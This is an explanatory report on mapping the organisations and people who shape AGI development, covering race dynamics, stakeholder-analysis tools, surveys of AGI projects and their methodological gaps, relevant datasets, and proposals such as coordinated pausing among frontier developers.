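# Mapping the organisations and people who shape AGI development, for planning coordination

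## What a stakeholder map is and why coordination planners want one

A stakeholder map is a structured record of the people and organisations that have a stake in an undertaking. It lists what each wants, what each can do, what position each has taken and what ties they have to one another. Managers and public agencies have used such maps for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to draw them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Definitions of AGI differ, and who belongs on the map can depend on which one is used. For example, a company that sells very capable specialised systems is building AGI only under some definitions.

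Most people who want a stakeholder map are trying to plan coordination. They want the organisations that build AGI to adjust their conduct to one another's, by agreement or shared expectation, and so reach a result that none could reach alone. This is difficult because an organisation may gain by hurrying. Suppose two companies are about equally close to AGI, and each could spend another six months testing its system before release. If both test, both are safer and neither falls behind. If only one tests, the other may reach AGI first and take most of the reward. Each company therefore has a reason to skip the testing whatever the other does, and if both skip it, both face a danger that neither wanted.

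This pressure to cut safety work because a rival may get there first is usually called race dynamics. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) described it as a risk that "lengthy and tedious" safety work stops being a priority once a race is on, and cited a formal model of such a race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The pressure doesn't require bad motives, since a developer who wants to help humanity as fast as possible will hurry too, as Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership pointed out after a workshop later that year.

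An agreement to slow down can remove the pressure only if it covers everyone who could overtake the parties to it. A promise between the two companies in the example does little if a third company is a month behind them and has promised nothing. Each company is likely to agree to hold back only if certain others do, and the number or set of others it requires is its participation threshold. There may also be spoilers, who are actors inside or outside the agreement able and willing to make it fail. So before drafting an agreement, a planner needs to know who would have to agree, what each would want in return, and who could make it fail.

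### Actors and stakeholders

An actor is an organisation or person whose decisions can change how AGI is developed. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect AGI development or is affected by it. Every actor is a stakeholder, but some stakeholders are usually not actors, such as a bookkeeper whose job an AI system may soon do. The most obvious actors are the frontier developers, the companies or projects whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached so far. A lever is any means an actor has of shaping AI development, such as a licence, a budget or a supply contract.

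Management scholars have long disagreed about how broadly to define "stakeholder". *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques* (Bryson, 2004) compares several definitions. R. Edward Freeman's, from 1984, includes anyone who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by them. Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann include only people or groups with the power to change the organisation's future. Bryson advises public bodies to start with the broad definition, because the choice determines "who and what counts". The two definitions differ unusually widely for AGI, since the narrow one covers few enough people to meet in one room and the broad one covers nearly everyone.

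Part of the case for stakeholder mapping comes from Paul Nutt's study of 400 strategic decisions, which Bryson summarises. Half of the decisions failed, meaning that the organisations never carried them out, carried them out only in part, or got poor results. Nutt attributed much of this to decision makers neglecting the interests of key stakeholders and the information those stakeholders held. This is reasonable evidence about organisations pursuing their own plans, but an agreement among rivals is a different undertaking. Bryson himself only hypothesises that competent stakeholder analysis makes success more likely.

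### The power–interest grid and the salience model

The power–interest grid sorts stakeholders into four cells by their power to affect an issue and their interest in it, meaning they have something to win or lose. Bryson describes a planning group writing each name on a sticky label, placing the labels on the grid one by one, and moving them until everyone accepts the positions. Stakeholders with both power and interest are "players". Those with an interest but little power are "subjects", those with power but little direct interest are "context setters", and the rest are the "crowd". The group can then draw lines between the labels to show who influences whom, which often reveals a party that matters mainly because it influences a player.

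Under a proposal that frontier developers test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, the developers are players and a patients' group worried about engineered diseases is a subject. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines for printing advanced chips, is arguably a context setter, because its choice of customers affects what developers can build but rules on testing models barely affect its business. If the proposal instead required chip makers to track where their products go, ASML would have much more at stake and might well become a player. A planner therefore needs a separate grid for each proposal.

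Bryson takes this grid, with power and interest as its axes, from Eden and Ackermann's 1998 book. Writers often credit it to A. L. Mendelow, but the grid in Mendelow's *Environmental Scanning* (1981) plots power against dynamism, roughly how quickly the surroundings that give a stakeholder its power are changing. Mendelow wanted to tell a firm how closely to watch each stakeholder. Powerful parties in fast-changing surroundings needed continuous watching, powerful parties in stable surroundings needed only occasional attention, and weak parties in stable surroundings needed none.

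For AGI, the older axis may deserve a revival, because positions in the industry shift so fast that a map goes out of date within a year or two. Mendelow's four sources of power also apply well to AGI: holding resources that others need, dictating the alternatives open to them, having authority, and having influence. A sole supplier has power because its customers have no alternative, and it loses that power once a substitute appears. Writers on AI call such a supplier a chokepoint when many developers depend on it and cannot quickly replace it. Following Mendelow, planners can test for a chokepoint by checking whether substitutes are available.

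The salience model adds considerations that the grid leaves out. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed it in 1997 to explain which claims managers attend to first. It ranks parties by how many of three attributes they have. A party has power if it can get its way against resistance, legitimacy if others accept its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is pressing and matters a great deal to the party making it. A party with all three is a "definitive" stakeholder. Bryson draws on this work when he tells planners to weigh each party's power, legitimacy and capacity to get attention.

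Junior programmers whose employers are replacing them with AI systems have an urgent claim that most people would call legitimate, but they have little power, so the salience model classes them as "dependent" stakeholders. If a legislature takes up their cause, its backing gives them power and they move to the top rank. A criminal group that has stolen a developer's AI model and is demanding a ransom has power and urgency but no legitimacy, so it is classed as "dangerous". The grid would show the programmers only as "subjects", while the salience model points to what they lack and who might supply it. However, the salience model describes whom managers do notice, so a planner who treats its ranking as advice will put the powerless near the bottom only because managers usually do.

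Both tools also assume a firm or agency at the centre, with managers who decide whom to satisfy. AGI development has nobody in that position. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) finds "no single centre of control" over frontier AI and points instead to several partly independent centres, each with its own lever and each watching the others. A planner can still use the grid and the salience model, but has to put a proposed agreement at the centre instead of an organisation, and ask what each party could do to that agreement.

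### Early maps of the AGI race

Attempts at this kind of mapping for AGI go back at least to 29 May 2017, when the AI Roadmap Institute held a six-person workshop in Prague. GoodAI, a Prague company that researches general AI, had founded the institute and hosted the workshop, and Afanasjeva and colleagues list four of the six participants as GoodAI staff. The group drew up what they called an extensive but not exhaustive list of actors who might join an AI race, along with the actions open to them and the conditions they would face.

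They also published two example roadmaps of the race. One was a simple timeline, read from top to bottom, with the relevant actors, actions and risk factors beside each state of affairs. The other, which GoodAI had drawn before the workshop, was a branching diagram in which each node was a state of the world and each link was a decision by a main actor, such as a company, a government or a rogue group. It began with an imaginary company, C1, becoming the first to develop AGI, and followed C1's dilemmas to outcomes coloured green, orange or red.

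The participants ran into two difficulties that any later mapmaker will also face. A roadmap for the near term looks very different from one for the long term, and the actors disagree about how much time is left. A roadmap also depends on whose viewpoint it takes, since a move that seems best to C1 may alarm a government. The participants reported that working through the actors' dilemmas often led them to cooperation as a way to make the race less severe, and they suggested starting with low-stakes matters such as joint safety research. They reached this conclusion from imagined cases, and most of them worked for a company that is itself one of the actors on the map.

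A second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, brought in people from universities, other companies and research institutes. According to Rosa and colleagues, participants in one exercise considered what motivates the key stakeholders, what levers they have to promote their goals, and what might give them an incentive to cooperate. These questions are close to the column headings of a modern stakeholder map. The participants also listed future generations as stakeholders, whom a definition limited to the powerful would exclude. Some doubted whether the race was a bad thing, since competition can also help the best solutions emerge. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) extended the C1 diagram through three scenarios. GoodAI concluded that collaboration between key actors was one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes, and that finding the right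 incentives to cooperate at each point remained one of the biggest challenges.

Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks and benefits of new technologies, held a strategy meeting in 2018. In the white paper that followed, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues observed that actors can be divided by nation, type of organisation or closeness of ideology, and that each division leads to a different model of coordination. A planner's choice of division therefore partly determines the remedy, even before any names are on the map. Someone who sorts actors by nation will tend to think of treaties. Someone who sorts them by type will notice that companies in different countries resemble one another, and may think of an industry code. Sorting by ideology could group a cautious laboratory in one country with cautious officials in another, and suggest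 informal talks between them.

The same white paper warned against grouping actors too broadly. It noted that American discussion often treated China as one entity with one AI drive, when many agencies and companies there pursue different agendas. It also called for a "comprehensive mapping" of current actors' motives, since developers seeking long-term profit, intellectual progress or social good will each need a different reason to hold back. The paper could draw on a 2017 survey of AGI projects, but a list of who is building AGI does not show what any of them would accept in exchange for slowing down.

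### Key actors, levers and pathways

Five years later, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) made the fullest attempt to organise the options for governing advanced AI. It reviewed the literature and proposed dividing the options into three layers. Key actors are those whose decisions will significantly affect outcomes, either directly or by strongly affecting the decisions of others. Levers are the tools they use to do this. Pathways of influence are the ways other parties, who need not be key actors themselves, can get a key actor to use its levers in a particular way. For example, a company's board is a key actor, its authority to pause research is a lever, and a campaign by employees to make the board use that authority is a pathway.

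Levers and pathways can overlap. Maas lists strikes and walkouts among the levers of civil society, but from the board's perspective they are a pathway to its decision. A planner may do best to treat the layers as a chain and trace who can influence whom. Maas sorts the actors into seven groups.

| Group | Some of Maas's examples | Some of the levers he lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Baidu Research | Safety testing; board authority to pause research |
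| Cloud and hardware suppliers | Amazon Web Services, TSMC, ASML | Supply-chain chokepoints; performance caps on chips |
| Industry bodies and academia | Frontier Model Forum, the NeurIPS conference | Coordinated pauses; publication norms |
| Governments | US federal agencies, China's State Council, the European Commission | Licensing, bans, export controls |
| Standard-setting organisations | ISO, IEEE | Technical safety standards |
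| International organisations | OECD, UN Security Council | Treaty negotiations, inspections |
| Public, civil society and media | Human Rights Watch, the technology press | Lawsuits, protest, investigative journalism |

Maas called the review a snapshot and guessed that it captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions. Some of its entries also need careful reading. For example, he gives Intel 62 per cent of the market for graphics processors and Nvidia 20 per cent. That count presumably includes the graphics units inside office computers, and a planner who used it as a guide to who makes the chips that train AI models would wrongly approach Intel first.

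In 2023 Maas found "no clear, integrated map" of the advanced AI governance landscape, including its actors and policy proposals, or of its gaps. Researchers have since mapped parts of it. Mackenzie, Punj and Perez (2025), in *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, used personalised questionnaires to learn how decision makers in academia, government, business and civil society experience and use their levers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) includes a network diagram that links about 60 named people in leading roles to around 40 organisations and traces their moves between them, so it shows ties between people well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assigns responsibilities according to how much control, information and capacity to respond each actor has, which comes close to a map of levers. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories do some of the mapping themselves, each publishing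 a "governance map" and a register of decisions.

A planner could combine these and still not know where to begin, because a list of actors does not rank them. Maas was explicit that the importance of each actor "differs hugely between worldviews and approaches". Five views compete over who matters most:

- The leading developers matter most, because they decide what to train, how carefully to test it and when to release it.
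- Governments matter most, because they can make rules that bind developers and can negotiate with other states.
- The suppliers of chips, data centres and money matter most, because developers cannot build at the frontier without them.
- Individuals and expert communities matter most, because a fairly small number of founders, researchers and advisers shape what companies and governments do.
- The people whom AGI will affect must be included, whether or not they have power now, because the outcome is theirs to live with.

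## How surveys of AGI projects were compiled and what they missed

All five views presuppose a list of who is building AGI. The fullest public lists came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that studies threats to civilisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from wider searching, and the field almost certainly did not grow by more than half in three years, as the totals might suggest. Anyone who needs to know whether such a list includes every party to a possible agreement therefore has reason to be cautious.

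Earlier surveys had compared the technical designs of AGI systems. Baum instead asked who ran each project, from which country, with what goals and with how much attention to safety. The number of projects was also of interest because, in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise it, the danger rises as more projects compete and as their capabilities become more equal.

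### Finding and sorting the projects

Baum worked only from public material. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, he went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conference and two online lists. He added keyword searches and his own knowledge, then followed up the leads these produced. The survey took several months and filled 99 pages, according to the institute's newsletter.

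The 2020 team repeated this with newer volumes and added Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Readers of the first survey also suggested projects. The team gathered most of its data between June and September 2020.

A project counted as active if it had shown any visible activity, such as a paper, a blog post or a website change, within a three-year window (2018 to 2020 for the second survey). The activity didn't have to show progress towards AGI, because a project might keep its research private. The rule suits academic groups, which can go a year between papers, but it also counted a company that publicly closed in 2019 as active in 2020.

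The team sorted every candidate into one of five categories:

- Active AGI projects, of which there were 72.
- Projects that were active in 2015–2017 and had since stopped, where the team had new information to code.
- Other notable projects, 69 in all. These included older projects that had ended, brain-science programmes, safety research groups and corporate AI groups that the team judged to be working on narrower systems.
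- Projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, of which there were 39. Some may have used the term to attract attention.
- Candidates not worth including.

The team also left out projects that worked only on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This exclusion looks much more important now than it did then. The team made it because too many groups used deep learning to examine one by one, and including them all would have swamped the rest of the list.

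### Coding the seven attributes

The team read what it could find about each active project and sorted the information into categories, which social scientists call coding. Some projects had more than one institution or goal, so the counts in those rows of the table add up to more than 72.

| Attribute | Coding rule | Result in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institution | The type of body that hosts the project, with up to two types each | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 7 with no institution, 6 public companies, 6 non-profit, 3 government |
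| Open-source code | Whether anyone can download some of the AGI code | 33 yes, 5 on request, 34 no |
| Military ties | "Yes" for any link, however small, and "no" only on a clear statement | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 undetermined |
| Nation | One lead country, plus any partner countries | 32 led from the US, 5 from China, 4 from the UK, 29 from elsewhere, 2 with no known location |
| Stated goals | Only explicit statements by the project or its staff | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit, 18 unspecified, a few others |
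| Safety engagement | "Active" for dedicated work, "moderate" for acknowledging the issue, "dismissive" for rejecting it | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unspecified |
| Size | Five bands, from about 5 full-time staff or fewer to about 50 or more, with some allowance for funding and output | 30 small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large |

The United States led 44 per cent of the projects and was a partner in nine more. Most of the other projects were in countries allied with it, which Fitzgerald and colleagues thought would make international policy easier. China led five projects and was a partner in four, and the US was involved in six of those nine. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this suggested a relationship "more cooperative than competitive".

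That inference is weak because a satellite office was enough to make a country a partner. AIBrain, a California company with an office in Shenzhen, counted as a link between the US and China because its website footer listed both locations. Such an office shows where a company does business, but it is little evidence of whether Americans and Chinese would cooperate on safety.

Most of the nine military ties were grants from American military research agencies to university groups doing basic science. The two main exceptions were Cyc, a company project in Texas that had done terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and Soar, a University of Michigan project with a spin-off company that advertised military applications. The team concluded that the public record showed no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but it didn't cover secret programmes. It also couldn't determine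 whether another 61 projects had military ties, so nine is a minimum.

The safety finding needs similar care. The team reported that most projects were not active on safety, but for 38 of the 72 it had found nothing about safety. Finding nothing is decent evidence of inactivity for one person's hobby project, but weaker evidence for a company, which may do safety work without publishing it, as the team acknowledged. The label "active" also covers very different attitudes. The team gave it to AERA, an Icelandic project, because of a paper arguing that certain design principles make safety easy to achieve. People who believe that have less reason to agree to a pause than people who think the problem is unsolved.

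### How much of the growth was real

To separate growth in the number of projects from better searching, the 2020 team recounted the projects active in 2017 using what it had since learned. It kept Baum's 45 and added 24 that were still active in 2020 and one, BasicAI, that had since stopped, for a total of 70 projects in 36 countries. Baum had therefore found at most 64 per cent of the projects active in 2017, since the revised count may also be incomplete. By 2020, 13 of the 70 had become inactive and 15 new ones had started, bringing the total to 72.

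The real increase was therefore from 70 to 72, although this comparison is slightly biased against 2020. Six of the 70 projects had no public presence in 2017 and were discovered only later, while the 2020 count could not include projects that were still hidden. Counting only projects that were visible at the time gives 64 in 2017 and 72 in 2020, an increase of eight. On either comparison, wider searching explains most of the apparent increase of 27.

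The team's sources also affected what kind of project it found. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader, so the old methods would have found only 13. Crunchbase lists companies, and the new entries were mostly companies. The number of projects in private companies rose by about a fifth, from a revised figure of 32 in 2017 to 39 in 2020. Baum's original 2017 list has only 11 such projects under the 2020 coding rules, so comparing it directly with the 2020 list would suggest that the number had more than tripled.

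Baum did much better with the larger projects. The only one he missed that wasn't small was Graphen, a medium-sized American company. This should reassure planners who care only about the biggest organisations only if the biggest organisations of the next few years are already big, and the four largest projects of 2020 suggest that they may not be.

### The four largest projects of 2020 and the frontier developers of 2026

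The 2020 survey rated four projects as large: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic programmes in Lausanne that aimed to simulate brains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, and covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Only OpenAI and DeepMind are on both lists.

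Part of the mismatch was unavoidable, because Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2020. That does not explain the two brain projects, which had many staff and, in the case of the Human Brain Project, institutions in 19 countries. A large staff does not show that a project is close to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size only because they couldn't assess capability from public statements, and they warned that it might be a "misleading proxy". Size was mainly useful for distinguishing serious organisations from hobbies.

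The rule on deep learning also led the 2020 team to leave out Google Brain, a Google AI group that it classed as working on narrow AI. The team did list DeepMind, which Google later merged with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. Facebook, now Meta, appeared only through CommAI, a project of medium size or smaller. The team also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba and found none, yet Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of frontier developers, lists Alibaba as a company of high interest.

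Today's frontier developers all rely on deep learning, so a survey that includes deep-learning groups only if they state an AGI aim can miss a future leader that doesn't use the term. The 2020 team wrote that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. Requiring a stated aim was reasonable for a small team reading websites one at a time, but a survey today should include organisations based on what their systems can do or how much computing power they use, whatever they say about AGI.

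Two other limits affect the whole list. The team searched only in English, so its count of five projects led from China is a minimum. It also took stated goals at face value. A company that marketed AGI as a product was not counted as having profit as a goal unless it said it wanted to make money. As a result, only three projects were listed with that goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies. This approach makes the coding easier to repeat, but a published mission is a poor guide to what a developer would accept in exchange for slowing down. The team suggested interviews as a remedy.

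### What a survey needs now

A new survey first has to settle what counts as one entry. The 2020 list included both DeepMind, a company, and AIXI, a mathematical theory of intelligence whose author was on leave at DeepMind. It counted OpenCog and SingularityNET separately, although Ben Goertzel led both. For planning coordination, the natural unit is the organisation whose leaders can delay or stop a model's training and enforce that decision. A laboratory inside a larger company gets its own entry if its head has that power. Otherwise, the parent company is the entry. The record should name the parent in either case, because a parent can overrule its laboratory's promises. The record can also list teams as notes.

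The seven attributes are a good starting set of fields, but some need splitting. Size should become separate fields for staff, funding, computing power and the measured ability of the best model. The field for military ties should distinguish research grants from weapons contracts. Instead of a single safety label, a new survey should record what each organisation has promised, when it has said it would pause, and whether it has kept its word. It should also record each organisation's levers and participation threshold, which neither earlier survey did.

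Every fact should have a source and two dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when the source reported it. Epoch AI does this for revenue. In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year. A later *Financial Times* report gave about $50 billion and explained that the higher figure came from an investor's analysis, which tried to add in revenue that OpenAI's cloud partners had kept. Epoch lists the lower figure, with a note on the one it replaced. If a survey had copied the higher figure without a date or source, the people maintaining it would have had no way to tell that it needed correcting.

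A map also needs to record the status of agreements between organisations. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and a map based on the headlines would have shown a very strong tie between the two. Epoch never recorded the deal as closed, and now describes it in its notes as probably cancelled or on hold.

Confidence ratings are harder to get right. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch's scheme, which rates a figure "confident" if it is specific and comes from a primary or official source, "likely" if it comes from a credible secondary source such as a news report citing insiders, and "uncertain" if the source is weaker or the claim is in real doubt. This works for staff numbers but would work badly for goals or safety, where an official statement is the easiest evidence to get and the most likely to flatter the company.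 In those fields, a survey should give its top rating only when the organisation's conduct supports its statements.

Two people should code each entry without seeing each other's answers. The 2020 team described no such check, though it did find errors when it reviewed Baum's work. It coded 46 data points differently from him, 22 because the project had changed, 18 because the coding rules had changed, and six to correct errors or oversights. Four of those six were in goals and safety, which depend most on judgement. One project, Leabra, went from "unspecified" to "moderate" on safety because the first survey had overlooked a paper. Six is a small number for 45 projects with seven attributes each, but it includes only the mistakes noticed by a three-person team that included Baum.

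Raw agreement between coders can make a survey look more reliable than it is. If two people labelled the 72 projects for safety at random, each using the four labels as often as the 2020 team did, they would still agree on about 37 per cent of the projects, mostly because both would often choose "unspecified". If two real coders agreed on 80 per cent, their Cohen's kappa would be 0.68, meaning they had covered 68 per cent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Planners could see which fields to trust if a survey published kappa for each one.

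The survey also needs a rule for updates. A three-year window is far too long now, since a survey in 2026 would count a team that disbanded in early 2024 as active. A workable rule might be to review each entry quarterly and within days of a merger, a major model release or a change of leadership. The survey could also mark values as out of date after a set period, perhaps six months for computing power and a year for legal structure.

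### Datasets that could fill the fields

Several maintained datasets already cover parts of this information, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gathers a number of them in one place. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT) covers far more companies in less depth.

| Dataset | What it could fill | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's AI companies (updated 23 November 2026) | Revenue, funding, staff, users and computing costs for 11 companies | Alibaba, and companies that mainly supply chips, cloud services or data |
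| Epoch's AI models | Developer, country and training details for 3,731 models | Organisations with no documented model, and training compute for 62 per cent of entries |
| Epoch's AI chip users (updated 9 September 2026) | Estimated computing power, with ranges, for five developers | All Chinese developers |
| Epoch's Frontier Lab Hiring (updated 25 November 2026) | Daily archive of job postings | Everyone except OpenAI and Anthropic |
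| PARAT (version of 18 December 2024) | AI publications, patents and hiring for 691 companies | Universities, government laboratories and much of the workforce outside the US |

Epoch's companies database is the closest to what a planner needs, and it grew from seven companies in September 2025 to 11 in November 2026. Epoch AI says it has no formal criteria for choosing companies, but it prioritises those that are commercially important or whose general-purpose models are near the frontier. It left out Alibaba for lack of data, and the 2020 survey also omits Alibaba, for an unrelated reason. The funding figures concentrate on companies that do little besides AI, so the database has less information on laboratories funded by a parent company such as Google.

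A planner can group the models in Epoch AI's database by developer to see who is producing advanced systems, including organisations that don't declare AGI as an aim. Epoch AI names the developing organisation for 98 per cent of the models. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days but says less prominent ones may take months, so a new developer's early models are likely to be among the slower additions.

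PARAT has a similar delay. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that lags in PARAT's patent and publication data particularly affect new companies. The first six companies in the table, Alphabet, Microsoft, IBM, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba, are all long established. PARAT is better for finding large companies that a survey missed than for spotting important new ones.

The datasets divide organisations differently, so combining them takes some care. PARAT has a single entry for Alphabet, which includes Google. Epoch's models database treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as different organisations, and its companies database counts staff for Google's main AI division. Merging the three requires a table that matches each name to the survey's own entries. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists a file of company aliases that would help.

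None of these datasets has a field for goals, safety commitments or military ties. Those are among the facts a negotiator most wants, and someone still has to code them by hand.

### Estimating the missing entries

The 36 per cent that Baum missed was found only because someone searched again three years later. A quicker way to estimate how much a list has missed is to have two teams compile lists separately and see how far they overlap. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

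Suppose one team finds 40 projects, another finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's projects. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all projects, the first team's 40 projects are also about half of all projects, so the total is about 80. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list sizes divided by the number of shared projects (here, 40 × 50 ÷ 25). The two lists contain 65 different projects, so about 15 are on neither. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 67 to 92 for the total.

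The method assumes that being on one list makes a project no more likely to be on the other. Famous projects break that assumption, because every team finds them. Suppose there are really 120 projects, of which 20 are famous and on both lists. The first team also finds 20 of the 100 obscure projects, and the second finds 30. If those searches are independent, about six obscure projects should be on both lists. The lists again have 40 and 50 entries, but they now share 26, so the formula gives 77 projects instead of 120. A survey should therefore estimate the two groups separately. Here that gives 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100 obscure projects, and adding the 20 famous ones gives the correct total of 120.

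Failing to match a project's different names raises the estimate instead. If the teams recorded five of the 25 shared projects under different names and nobody noticed, the overlap would appear to be 20 and the estimate would rise to 100.

The two published surveys can't provide such an estimate, because the 2020 team started from Baum's list and so was certain to find everything on it. The team also didn't report how many of Baum's projects a search of Crunchbase or GitHub alone would have found. A new survey could avoid both problems with little extra work if its two teams searched without seeing each other's results and recorded every source in which each project turned up.

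Even a perfectly designed two-list comparison can't estimate the number of secret projects. The formula uses the projects that one team found and the other missed to estimate how many both missed. This works only if every project had some chance of being on each list, and a classified government programme has practically no chance of being on either. In the first example, the two lists would be the same whether there were no secret projects or 40, and the estimate would be 80 in both cases. The six projects that were invisible in 2017 show that hidden projects exist, but they were small private ventures that later chose to reveal themselves, so they are weak evidence about programmes meant to stay hidden.

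Physical evidence may be better for detecting large secret projects, since they would still need chips. A planner could subtract the estimated number of AI chips that known developers use from the estimated number that manufacturers have shipped. The difference would give a rough upper limit on the computing power available to hidden projects. That limit would be very loose, because it would also include the chips of all ordinary business customers.

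## The view that the leading developers matter most

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. If all of them held back, the frontier would stay where it was until a follower caught up. They can also act faster than legislatures, which may take years to pass a law. A company can postpone training runs by an internal decision, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites slow lawmaking as a reason for companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

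Developers also know most about their own models. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its research. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the systems behind the speed-up. A government that watched only released products would have missed them.

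The remaining argument is that small groups agree more easily. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who contributes to a shared benefit bears the whole cost of the contribution but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a piece of safety research costs a developer 15 units and is worth 100 to the industry, because it makes a ruinous accident less likely. With five equal developers, each gets 20 of that benefit, so any of them would gain by doing the research alone. With 20 developers, each gets only 5, so none would. Members of a small group can also see who isn't contributing.

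Olson's argument applies better to shared research than to a pause. Research by one developer helps the rest even if they do nothing, whereas a pause by four developers can fail completely if a fifth carries on. Olson saw a similar problem among companies that restrict output to raise prices. A holdout can take the sales that the others give up, so the group may need every member, and each member can then demand a lot in return for joining. Agreement can therefore be hard to reach even among a small group of AGI developers.

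### How small the group is

The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score, has changed hands at least twice. OpenAI led in March 2023 with GPT-4, and its later models o1 and GPT-5 also reached the top. Google took the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI later regained it.

Which developer leads depends on the measure. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged largely on commercial grounds that Anthropic was winning the race. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of a recent Amodei essay, reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading group, and a planner gains little by ranking them.

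The distance to the followers matters more. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that the American frontier developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. He has an interest in how large that lead looks, but Epoch AI reached a similar figure. Around the start of 2026, it calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

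In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average. That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese figure, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The estimates evidently depend a good deal on the period and the method of averaging, so planners should treat them as rough.

The list's length depends on how far behind a developer can be and still count. The placements below are inferences from these gaps, because nobody has measured every company on the same day.

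| Cut-off behind the leader | Developers probably inside it | What an agreement would then need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Consent from three companies, all American or American-owned |
| Six months | Also SpaceXAI and Meta, and at times the best Chinese developer | Consent from companies with much less shared history on safety |
| Twelve months | Also several Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | Involvement of at least two governments, and some policy on open-weight releases |

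The right cut-off depends on how long the agreement will last. The three-month list may be enough for a six-week delay, but everyone on the twelve-month list could reach today's frontier during a year's pause.

The list can also grow without any follower narrowing the gap in points. A follower's lag in months is the time since the leader had the follower's present score. If the leader gains ten points a year, a follower ten points behind is 12 months behind. If the leader's pace has doubled to 20 points a year, the same gap is only six months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a similar acceleration. Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

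If the leading developers keep their best models in-house for months while followers release theirs promptly, a comparison of released models will make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

### What developers can agree among themselves

The developers already have a body for working together, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and risk management and has helped fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, so a developer that discovers a way round a model's safeguards can warn its rivals through an existing channel. But the forum cannot order a pause, and its first six members did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

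Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed something more demanding in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers would pause together whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon.
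2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, which might include further training or release.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

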